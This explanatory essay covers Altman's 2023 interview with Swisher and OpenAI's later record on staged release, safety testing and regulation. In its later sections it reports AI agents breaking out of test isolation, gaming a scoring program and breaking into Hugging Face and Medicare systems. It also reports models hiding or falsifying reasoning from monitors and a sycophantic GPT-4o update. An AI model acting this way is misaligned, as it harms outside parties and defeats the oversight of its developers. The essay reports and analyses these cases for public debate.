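# Sam Altman's March 2023 interview with Kara Swisher, and what OpenAI did afterwards

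## The interview and the two sides in it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 21 March 2023 he gave an interview to Kara Swisher, a journalist who has covered the technology industry since the internet's early days, for her podcast On with Kara Swisher. The episode came out on 23 March, and New York magazine published an edited transcript as *Sam Altman on What Makes Him ‘Super Nervous’ About AI* (2023). Altman defended OpenAI's practice of releasing AI models to the public while they still had faults, asked governments to inspect firms like his own, and said that a limit on investors' profits kept OpenAI tied to its mission. Swisher told him she had heard founders talk this way before.

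At the time of the interview, ChatGPT was not quite four months old and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was a week old. Google launched its rival chatbot, Bard, on the day of the recording. All of these are based on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word in a sequence. Altman told Swisher that the models sometimes cite articles that do not exist because this training leads them to complete a pattern, whether or not the result is true. In January, Fortune (2023) had reported a new Microsoft investment in OpenAI of about $10 billion, on top of $3 billion since 2019, and a valuation for OpenAI of just under $29 billion.

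Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit charity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take outside investment. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a set limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025 and still controls the business, which is now a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must by law pursue a stated mission and weigh interests beyond its shareholders'.

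Swisher and Altman knew each other well. They had met when Altman, barely out of his teens, was running Loopt, a location-sharing app that failed. He later led Y Combinator, the best-known investor in very young start-ups. In her introduction to the episode of On with Kara Swisher, she described OpenAI as "very much for profit" and "a hundred percent scarier", and shortly afterwards told listeners that she really liked Altman.

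### Altman's argument

Altman's case begins with computing power. By the time OpenAI built GPT-2, a weak forerunner of GPT-4 released in 2019, its researchers had noticed that language models improve along a regular curve. As developers make a model larger and train it on more text with more computing power, its errors in predicting text shrink by an amount that can be forecast from smaller experiments. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Altman said he was persuaded by seeing "how predictably better we could make the system", and he concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was within reach. The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though in the interview Altman defined it only as "above some threshold where it's really good".

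A forecast that error will fall does not predict any particular ability. Altman was somewhat confident in his bet on scale, but he knew it could fail. "We could hit a wall anytime," he told Swisher. He expected "a big new algorithmic idea" to help stop the models from making things up, and the competitor he worried about was a few clever people in a garage with a different theory of how to build AGI.

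He was much more certain that no one could stop the technology from spreading. Swisher brought up a Stanford group that had produced a chatbot for about $600 by adapting a model that Meta had already trained at far greater cost. "This is totally unstoppable," Altman replied. He was talking about cheap models that anyone can download, but he reasoned the same way about AGI. If Americans waited for their government to build it, he said, other countries would "get an AGI and do whatever they want to us".

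Altman also thought the technology might be catastrophic. In 2015 he had written that "superhuman machine intelligence" was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. This is now more often called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across most fields. He thought such a system could be dangerous without being malicious. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, an episode of the podcast Offline, he considered it more likely that the system "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal. He had also called it the greatest technology ever. When Swisher put the two statements to him, he said he still believed both, and that in 2015 people had considered the position "extremely crazy".

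These beliefs leave little to decide except who builds the technology and under what conditions. Altman wanted a careful company to build it in public view. He favoured what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public in stages so that people adapt and faults come to light early. "You can't do that in the lab," he said, because the public finds uses and weaknesses that no amount of red-teaming would (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave so that its makers can fix the fault).

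Although OpenAI worked in public, it kept GPT-4's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it without the developer. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 through an API, a connection that let customers use the model without receiving its weights, so that OpenAI could still make repairs.

All this needed more money than any donor would give. OpenAI had approached the US government without success, and Altman said that in "a really well-functioning society" AGI would have been a government project. OpenAI therefore took private investment, with a profit cap to restrain it, and Altman asked for outside supervision, ranging from government auditors in OpenAI's offices to a world regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He also opposed giving AI companies full immunity like that of online platforms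 under Section 230, the US law that shields them from liability for what their users post.

The argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on the word "unstoppable", and Altman himself gave a reason to doubt it. Defending OpenAI against the charge of secrecy, he said that if it had not opened its API a few years earlier, Google and the others would not be releasing such models: "They would just be using it secretly to make Google search better." If so, OpenAI's own decisions helped cause the rush that he described as beyond anyone's control. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee turned critic of the industry, had recently told regulators in Washington much the same thing, and called it an arms race. Altman would probably reply that secret development is still development, and that the public is better off knowing about it. That is a fair point about secrecy, but it does not show that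 the pace was fixed.

### The benefits he hoped for

When asked for the greatest thing AI could do, Altman chose scientific discovery and gave curing diseases as the obvious example. He returned to the subject in CNN's *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026), an interview with Swisher that seems to date from the autumn of 2025, although CNN posted it the following May. He said there that GPT-5, a successor to GPT-4, was the first model to make its own discoveries, which were real but small. He had seen on Twitter that somebody had asked GPT-5 Pro to improve a mathematical proof and it had produced a new, better one. He also mentioned a project with Retro Biosciences, a company he has invested in that tries to return cells to a younger state, and said that AI had pushed the research years ahead. He expected AI to help treat most diseases by 2035, though he was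 relying on what biologists and drug companies told him. Swisher raised the time it takes to get a discovery into the clinic. Altman thought that an intelligence far greater than ours could work out human biology and explain it to us, which would help more with finding treatments than with testing them on patients.

His other favourite was the AI tutor. He said everyone in the world could have one on their phone, and children would grow up "smarter and more capable" than their parents. He was more careful in March 2024, on stage with Swisher in City Arts & Lectures' *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024), when an audience member complained that optimism about AI in schools seldom went further than a new tutoring bot. Altman said ChatGPT could do part of a teacher's work, but he remembered that his own best teachers had cared about him. He expected people to work out fairly easily where they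 wanted a machine and where they wanted a person. Swisher doubted that robots would replace teachers, and thought the poorest pupils, who often lack even textbooks, had the most to gain.

Swisher's own choice in 2023 had been health information for people who cannot afford care, and Altman agreed that it would be "transformative". By the time of the CNN interview, people were uploading their medical records to ChatGPT and asking it about their symptoms. They had also begun to use it as a therapist or close adviser, and Altman said he was increasingly worried about AI's effect on mental health.

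### Swisher's argument

Swisher agreed with much of what Altman said, including that OpenAI should probably not publish GPT-4's weights and that the government should have paid for the work. When she told him he was saying the right things, he answered, "Not saying," and wanted to know how she thought OpenAI was doing. She responded with a history of the internet.

In its early years, Swisher said, the mood was "gee-whiz" almost the whole time, and the people in charge "missed every single consequence". When Facebook introduced live video, she asked the company what would happen when somebody broadcast a murder or a suicide, and they called her a bummer. When Google was trying to buy Yahoo, she wrote that Microsoft had at least known its people were thugs. Google's founders were hurt and protested that they were nice. She told them that didn't matter, because "I don't know who runs your company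 in 20 years". A year later, on stage for City Arts & Lectures, she added that the deal would have left Google with 97% of the search market. She also said there that somebody bad always comes for a powerful technology, so people should worry about how much power is concentrated in one place when that happens.

This objection is stronger than a complaint about hypocrisy because it holds even if Altman meant every word. OpenAI can outlast both Altman and his good intentions.

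Swisher also argued that founders' good intentions often don't last. Near the end, Altman described a future of healthier lives and "material abundance" in which everyone's grandchildren would be far better off. "You do sound alarmingly like the people I met 25 years ago," Swisher said. Some of those founders had stayed as they were, but with many of the others "the greed seeped in, the money seeped in, the power seeped in". In the talk for City Arts & Lectures, she said they had lied to themselves. They believed they were there to change the world, found that they were making a great deal of money, and let the money take over. She said she would not mock a banker for wanting to make money, since bankers do not promise world peace. In NPR's *Kara Swisher is still drawn to tech despite her disappointments* (2024), she said she holds technology leaders to a higher standard "because they said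 it themselves".

Altman's resemblance to earlier idealistic founders is weak evidence about him, and by Swisher's account some of them remained idealists. Sincere founders and self-deceiving ones give much the same interviews, so the difference will show only later, when the mission starts to cost money. Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI at the start, thought it had already shown. Swisher read out his charge that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-seeking company controlled by Microsoft, and Altman said most of it was untrue.

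The phrase in the magazine's headline comes from this part of the conversation. Swisher remarked that the world was "spinning backward a little bit, in terms of authoritarians using this", and Altman said, "I am super-nervous about that." He meant AI in the hands of authoritarians, but a reader of the headline, or of the similar introduction to the print version, New York magazine's *On With Kara Swisher* (2023), could easily take him to mean AI in general. A few minutes later he made a broader admission, which made no headline. Swisher mentioned that some people saw him as an Icarus, and he asked whether that meant he was playing with something he did not fully understand. She said yes. "Well, we are messing around with something we don't fully understand," he said, and added that OpenAI was trying to find a responsible path through it.

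### What Swisher has said since

For a while Swisher thought better of Altman than of most of his peers. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back within days. Swisher, who covered the affair at the time, thought it was an ordinary power struggle at a fashionable company. Someone on the board's side had told her that humanity was doomed unless she helped to stop him, which she compared to the plot of *The Terminator*. At the City Arts & Lectures event in March 2024, Altman interviewed her and asked who in the industry was still genuine about changing the world. She instead praised people who knew what they were making and did not pretend it was more, and she included him: "I think you're very good that way." But when he promised "unbelievable prosperity", she pointed out that people in his position all say that, and asked what it meant.

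By the end of 2025 she was less sure even of OpenAI's business. In Masters of Scale's *Kara Swisher takes on big tech* (2025) she said it was "feeling a little Netscapey", a reference to Netscape, the browser company that led the early web and then lost its lead. In the CNN interview she returned to her old theme and asked Altman what he would say to people who thought OpenAI's talk of health was just marketing. He said health was probably among the top three uses of ChatGPT, but conceded that it was only one of the company's goals.

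Swisher's tone was harsher in 2026. The page for Newcomer's *Kara Swisher* (2026), a podcast interview from April, lists one chapter on whether she had been too close to Altman and another titled "Sam Is a Pleaser. It Became Manipulation," though the programme may have worded the titles. Calcalist's *Kara Swisher*, an interview with the Israeli business newspaper, quotes her directly. Speaking in the middle of the year, after Musk had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, she said everyone involved in the case had seemed petty and small. She worried that "this bunch of losers" ran companies on which the future of humanity depended. "Money matters to them more than anything else," she said. She no longer made an exception for Altman, and said that even when OpenAI develops medical applications, it is not necessarily doing so to help more people.

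## Does releasing AI in stages make it safer?

When Swisher asked Altman what he had meant by the greatest threat to humanity, he described different levels of threat. Some harms were already visible in 2023. AI could help people break into computers or spread disinformation, and an "economic transition" was coming. In the medium term, he worried that a "really bad actor" might get hold of a much stronger system and do as much damage as possible. Beyond that, he told On with Kara Swisher, there were "runaway AGI scenarios", familiar from science fiction, in which people lose control of the system.

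Altman's remedy for all three was staged release. It suits the everyday harms best, because a society can learn from many small frauds but may not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe.

### What has happened at each level

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, which had combined ChatGPT with older methods. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) reports that the Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. The centre's local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published under their names in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media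 drew little attention. Mass-produced text, which people feared most from chatbots in 2023, seems to have achieved the least. However, OpenAI can report only on the campaigns it catches using its own service.

Fortune (2025) reported that Altman expected jobs to change "pretty fast" and had no doubt that people would find new and better ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

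Computer security has changed more. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman and John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, discuss how AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Altman said OpenAI had known for a while that its models were getting good at finding such flaws. People can use this skill either to repair flaws or to exploit them.

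Bad actors have also misused AI, though less destructively than Altman imagined. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers were spying, not trying to cause damage. Biology is the greater worry, and *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) mentions that Stanford researchers have used AI to create a synthetic virus.

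No AI has run away in the sense Altman meant. But in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to, and they did it with a model OpenAI had never planned to release.

### What the argument needs

Altman had a third reason for releasing AI in stages, besides giving people and regulators time to adapt and exposing faults. He thought mistakes would do less harm now than later. When Swisher asked why he thought the stakes were low, he said "relatively" was the key word. In the text that New York magazine printed, he admitted that the stakes were no longer that low, but said they were low compared with "where we'll be a few years from now".

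Even if all of this is true, the policy could still fail, because it also depends on two things he did not mention. The first is that models do serious harm only after release. If a model can do serious damage while its makers are still testing it, staged release does not protect anyone from that damage. The second is that releasing models does not speed up competition among developers. If it does, each release takes away some of the time it was meant to provide.

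### Do people adapt?

Altman has great faith that people will adapt. An interviewer for TIME's *The Leadership Brief* asked him whether parents need a code word with their children, to be sure who is calling. He said, "I am worried, but we will adapt," and expected people to use code words for a while, then video checks, then cryptographic keys.

Altman has since found that people adapt more slowly than he thought. On 23 August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly, and that he had misjudged the speed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published the conversation in translation as *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026). He said people still buy from the same companies and work in the same way. He admitted that even though he has Codex, OpenAI's agent for computer work, he still picks through his email and copies text between chat windows much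 as he did 20 years ago. He was rather glad of this inertia because he thought it made the change smoother.

Staged release gives people time to prepare for AI, but Altman's own account suggests that many have carried on as before. This inertia is reassuring about jobs, yet it complicates the argument he made in 2023. A firm that ignores AI isn't adapting to it, and neither is a parent who has never heard of voice cloning. Inertia also slows down useful applications, while criminals can adopt new software without waiting for a company to approve it.

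### Faults that users find

The claim that the public finds problems testers miss has better support. Altman gave Swisher an example, though he didn't quite mean to. He said the first version of ChatGPT was "pretty left-biased" and blamed a stage of training in which people rate the model's answers. Users ran it through political questionnaires and published the results. He said the bias had since gone, but ChatGPT still had a reputation for it.

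A more serious case followed two years later, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Within days, users were posting many examples online. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and took about a day to restore the old version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before release, the model did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no test specifically for flattery, released it anyway.

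The episode partly supports Altman, because the public noticed the fault and OpenAI fixed it quickly. But OpenAI's own testers had sensed it first, and the company gave more weight to users' approval. Flattery also isn't hard to test for deliberately. The users' ratings are a bigger problem for his argument, because they helped cause the fault. Users are much less likely to report a chatbot for telling them they are right than for inventing a newspaper article.

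Altman seems to have accepted this point. By October 2025, he was more worried about AI accidentally persuading people than about AI deliberately trying to take over, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

### Keeping the weights

OpenAI could withdraw the update because GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's own computers. Altman wanted to keep the weights private partly so that the company could make such repairs. He also told Swisher he could not rule out that publishing GPT-4's weights would cause "some degree of havoc". Keeping the weights private also lets a company block users, as OpenAI did with the Russian and Iranian accounts. In 2019, OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights gradually to give people time to adapt. Others in the field ridiculed it for this, but Altman said he stood by the decision.

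Because OpenAI keeps its model weights private, outsiders cannot examine the models' inner workings and have to take much of what the company says about them on trust. The protection is also temporary. Altman expected "very good open source versions" of such models within a few years, and nobody can withdraw those once they are released. Keeping the weights private delays the day when anyone can run a model of a given strength, which has some value, particularly if defenders use the time.

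Altman later came to think OpenAI had been too closed. In January 2025 he wrote on Reddit that it had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. Soon afterwards, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he hinted at new open models. In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

OpenAI could not withdraw these models once they were released, so it had to test for the worst risks beforehand. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Even then it did worse than o3, which OpenAI already sold and rated below its threshold for high risk. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what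 other open models could already do. This testing was sensible, and it was the kind of work that Altman had told Swisher "you can't do" in a lab. Evidently a company can do a good deal of it there when it can't withdraw a model after release.

### Did OpenAI start a race?

Swisher asked Altman about Tristan Harris's charge that OpenAI had set off an arms race. Meta, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Baidu were all rushing out chatbots, she said, and Microsoft had just laid off an ethics team in its AI division. Altman did not dispute the charge. He called for regulation and industry norms, and said he was nervous about the "shortcuts" that other companies seemed to want to take by releasing models without all the safety features. When she asked what he could do about that, he said, "Nothing," then corrected himself and said OpenAI could talk to its rivals, push for rules and share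 what it had learned.

Altman said OpenAI had behaved differently. He said it was an open secret in Silicon Valley that GPT-4 had been ready for a long time, and that people had urged him to stop keeping it from society, but "we just wanted to take the time to get it right". He was right about the delay. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it under its own name in March 2023, although Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running an early version since February.

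The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), which OpenAI published with the model, is less helpful to Altman. It gives the fear of a race in which safety standards decline as one reason for the long wait before release. OpenAI had hired expert forecasters to estimate how the launch would affect the pace of the field, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would slow it down. OpenAI launched anyway. That choice can be defended, since forecasters may be wrong and Google was not going to pause for six months. Still, a week before the interview, OpenAI had published evidence for Harris's side of the argument.

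OpenAI spent much less time testing later models. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* that OpenAI squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May 2024. The company said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that testers who had once had months now had days. They had six months to test GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is plausible for known dangers, but an automated test cannot find a danger nobody has thought to look for.

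The pressure had not eased by 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut back its use of Anthropic's models after a dispute over safety, and that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours. That June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, and both released their most powerful models yet in the same fortnight. An Anthropic researcher told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Altman said much the same about shortcuts in 2023, and if each company believes this of the others, none of them slows down.

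All of this makes it hard to argue that releasing models had no effect on the pace of the AI race. It doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the race, which might have begun a year or two later without ChatGPT.

### Harm before release

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a test of its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of a model that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. Over the next few days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. They broke into dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

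These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators came from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the trouble usually began when agents were given impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but most joined in anyway. The attack gained them nothing, because the scoring program did not make the check they were trying to get round.

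The damage was limited, but this is the pattern Altman described in 2015, with a test score as the unrelated goal.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot". Its frank account weakens the case for staged release. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so no customer had used it and society had had no chance to adapt to it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people handling a related security problem in July did not grasp what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. California has since sued the company over the attack.

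The account also gives Altman's side some support. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it puts on its public products because it wanted to see what the models could do. When its researchers later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The monitoring system OpenAI now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The public was therefore getting a much safer version than the one OpenAI was testing internally. Years of dealing with the public had arguably taught OpenAI how to build those protections, but not to use them in its own tests.

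GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time, also took part in the attack in a smaller role, and ordinary use had not prepared anyone for that.

Anthropic and Meta also reported similar escapes during their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. All but a few involved an Anthropic model. Companies also use models they have not released. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic describes a model that its staff use heavily and that it has no plans to sell. Altman and Collison discussed how to confine models that are smarter than people, which is still an unsolved problem.

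### When the stakes are no longer low

If mistakes do more harm as models improve, there must be a point at which a company should stop making them in public. Altman did not tell Swisher where that point was. OpenAI came close to it in August 2026, when it slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI also paused part of its training. Anthropic said that with the right safeguards it did not need to pause.

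After a short delay, OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. This differs from the staging Altman described in 2023, because the public gets a weaker version while selected experts look for faults in the full one. That seems a clear improvement for a model that can break into other companies' systems.

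Altman still defends learning from how people use AI. He told Senra that he rejects dividing the industry into people who want speed and people who want safety, and that companies should work out safety step by step in the real world. He sounded more cautious three weeks later. Shontell (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, reports him as saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. He also alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down until safety research catches up. In 2023 he had presented release itself as the careful course, but now he was also promising to hold back. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed agreed limits on how capable models may become.

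Some of the people who build the models doubt that releasing them in stages will be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. She reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which she described as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control even in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

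Altman wanted to learn from weak models how to handle strong ones, which works only if strong models fail in similar ways. Mills describes a fear that they may not. According to her sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. A researcher told her that models smarter than their makers will be able to trick them, and that many existing methods of control will then stop working. Lessons from GPT-4o's flattery would be of little use against such a model.

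Staff at both companies are now debating whether to keep future models internal. That would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but it would also end the public scrutiny that Altman thought essential. After the Hugging Face incident, nobody can assume that an unreleased model is harmless. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

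## The regulation Altman asked for and OpenAI's later conduct

If a model can do damage before it is released, someone outside the company needs to know what it can do before then. In New York magazine's transcript of the interview, Altman asked for government "insight into the capabilities of our latest stuff, released or not", and into how OpenAI audits its models, collects its data and plans its big training runs. When Swisher mentioned that the investor Reid Hoffman wanted a blue-ribbon panel, Altman didn't object to panels but said he meant "government auditors sitting in our buildings".

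Altman made three other proposals. He wanted companies whose systems might become AGI to answer to a global regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wanted existing agencies to regulate the uses of AI, so the US Food and Drug Administration would oversee an AI medical adviser under updated rules. He also wanted a new liability law. He opposed "full immunity" for AI companies, though he understood why they might want some limits, and he thought that if people altered a model, the last person to do so should be liable.

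Swisher also asked about the European Union, which was drafting its AI Act and considering whether to class ChatGPT as "high-risk". Altman said both a total ban and no regulation would be wrong. He said he could imagine plenty of sensible restrictions but did not know the latest draft well enough to judge it.

### Licences

Altman went further on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. *Senate Hearing 118-037* records Senator Lindsey Graham asking whether the government should license these tools through an agency that could take the licence away. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman said. The IBM witness did not want a new agency. Altman described the rest of his plan to Senator John Kennedy, according to a transcript on Hygonews. Models would have to pass set tests before release, such as showing that they could not copy themselves and escape,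 and independent experts would audit the results.

Altman wanted this regulation to cover only models above some threshold of ability. Six days later he and two other OpenAI founders published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects and restrict what they released. The founders wanted to exempt weaker models from licences and audits, which they called burdensome. OpenAI could therefore oppose a rule on ordinary chatbots without contradicting Altman.

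### Brussels

Before the interview, OpenAI had already lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) is based on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission. In June 2022, OpenAI's staff told officials they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would bring strict duties of transparency and human oversight. That September, the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It asked the EU to drop an amendment covering AI that produces text or images people might mistake for human work. The European Parliament left the amendment out of the version it approved in June 2023.

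OpenAI also wanted exemptions for some uses of AI in schools and workplaces, such as drafting job advertisements, or exam questions for a teacher to check. These requests were reasonable enough, since a drafted job advertisement poses little danger. But Altman had recommended to Swisher that AI below the frontier be regulated by use, and OpenAI was asking for less of that kind of regulation too. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the company boasted about its safety measures but opposed making them a legal minimum.

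Most of this lobbying took place before the interview, so it isn't evidence that Altman later changed his mind. But it makes his answer to Swisher look rather thin, because OpenAI had written to EU officials about the high-risk label six months earlier. In May 2023 he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, then said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI supported the lighter duties, including risk assessments, that the Parliament chose for powerful general models, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for those models, which Meta refused to sign.

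### Sacramento and Washington

In 2024 SB 1047, a California bill aimed at the strongest AI models, came close to becoming law. According to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*, it covered models costing more than $100 million to develop. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down. The bill was milder than Altman's Senate plan because it did not require a licence.

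OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill. In a letter of 21 August to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) repeated its support for federal regulation. The company argued that only a "clear federal framework" would keep the United States ahead of China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Two former OpenAI researchers also wrote to object to the company's stance, as DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

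A company can sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state laws, so the test was what OpenAI would say about a national law. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its ideas for a national AI plan. It asked for relief from state AI laws and, in their place, a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that he said it would be "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release. The question was loaded, as an automatic transcript on Coconote shows that he was asked about following the EU into "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Still, the licences he had proposed two years earlier were a form of prior approval, and he did not mention that he had once wanted a lighter version of such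 a process. When another senator suggested that the government's standards institute, NIST, might set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Asked whether the industry could regulate itself, he said that some policy was good but that it was "easy for it to go too far", according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025).

*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who compared the two testimonies and concluded that Altman had switched his position. That seems right. OpenAI's defenders can point to its consistent preference for federal rules, which explains the letter to Wiener well but not why OpenAI asked for voluntary rules once the subject was federal ones. However, Congress was nowhere near passing a licensing law in 2025, so Altman was hardly avoiding one. His request changed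 from regulation to speed as the senators' priority changed from regulating AI to beating China.

California tried again with a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to count a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Newsom signed the law that September without this change.

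In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on the 2026 elections. The fund opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Brockman gave as a private citizen, so the fund's aims are not OpenAI's official policy.

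### What governments get to see

Of Altman's proposals, OpenAI did the most to carry out the one for government insight. In August 2024 it agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before the full version came out that December. In 2025 OpenAI said that American testers had found a way to take control of computers that its ChatGPT agent was using, and that it had fixed the fault within one business day.

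This work is useful, and few other industries invite it. But OpenAI gives the access voluntarily, and testers who examine a model shortly before launch see much less than an auditor working inside the company would. The difference became clear in Australia.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which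 runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", and Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that he complained OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

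Auditors in OpenAI's offices would probably have missed the break-in at the time, since OpenAI's own staff missed it for weeks. But they could have learned of it in August, and the victim would not have had to wait another month. An American auditor would also have needed a way to warn the Australian government and a duty to do so. The need for such cross-border warnings is a better argument for an international body than the comparison with nuclear weapons, because it is convincing even without a catastrophe.

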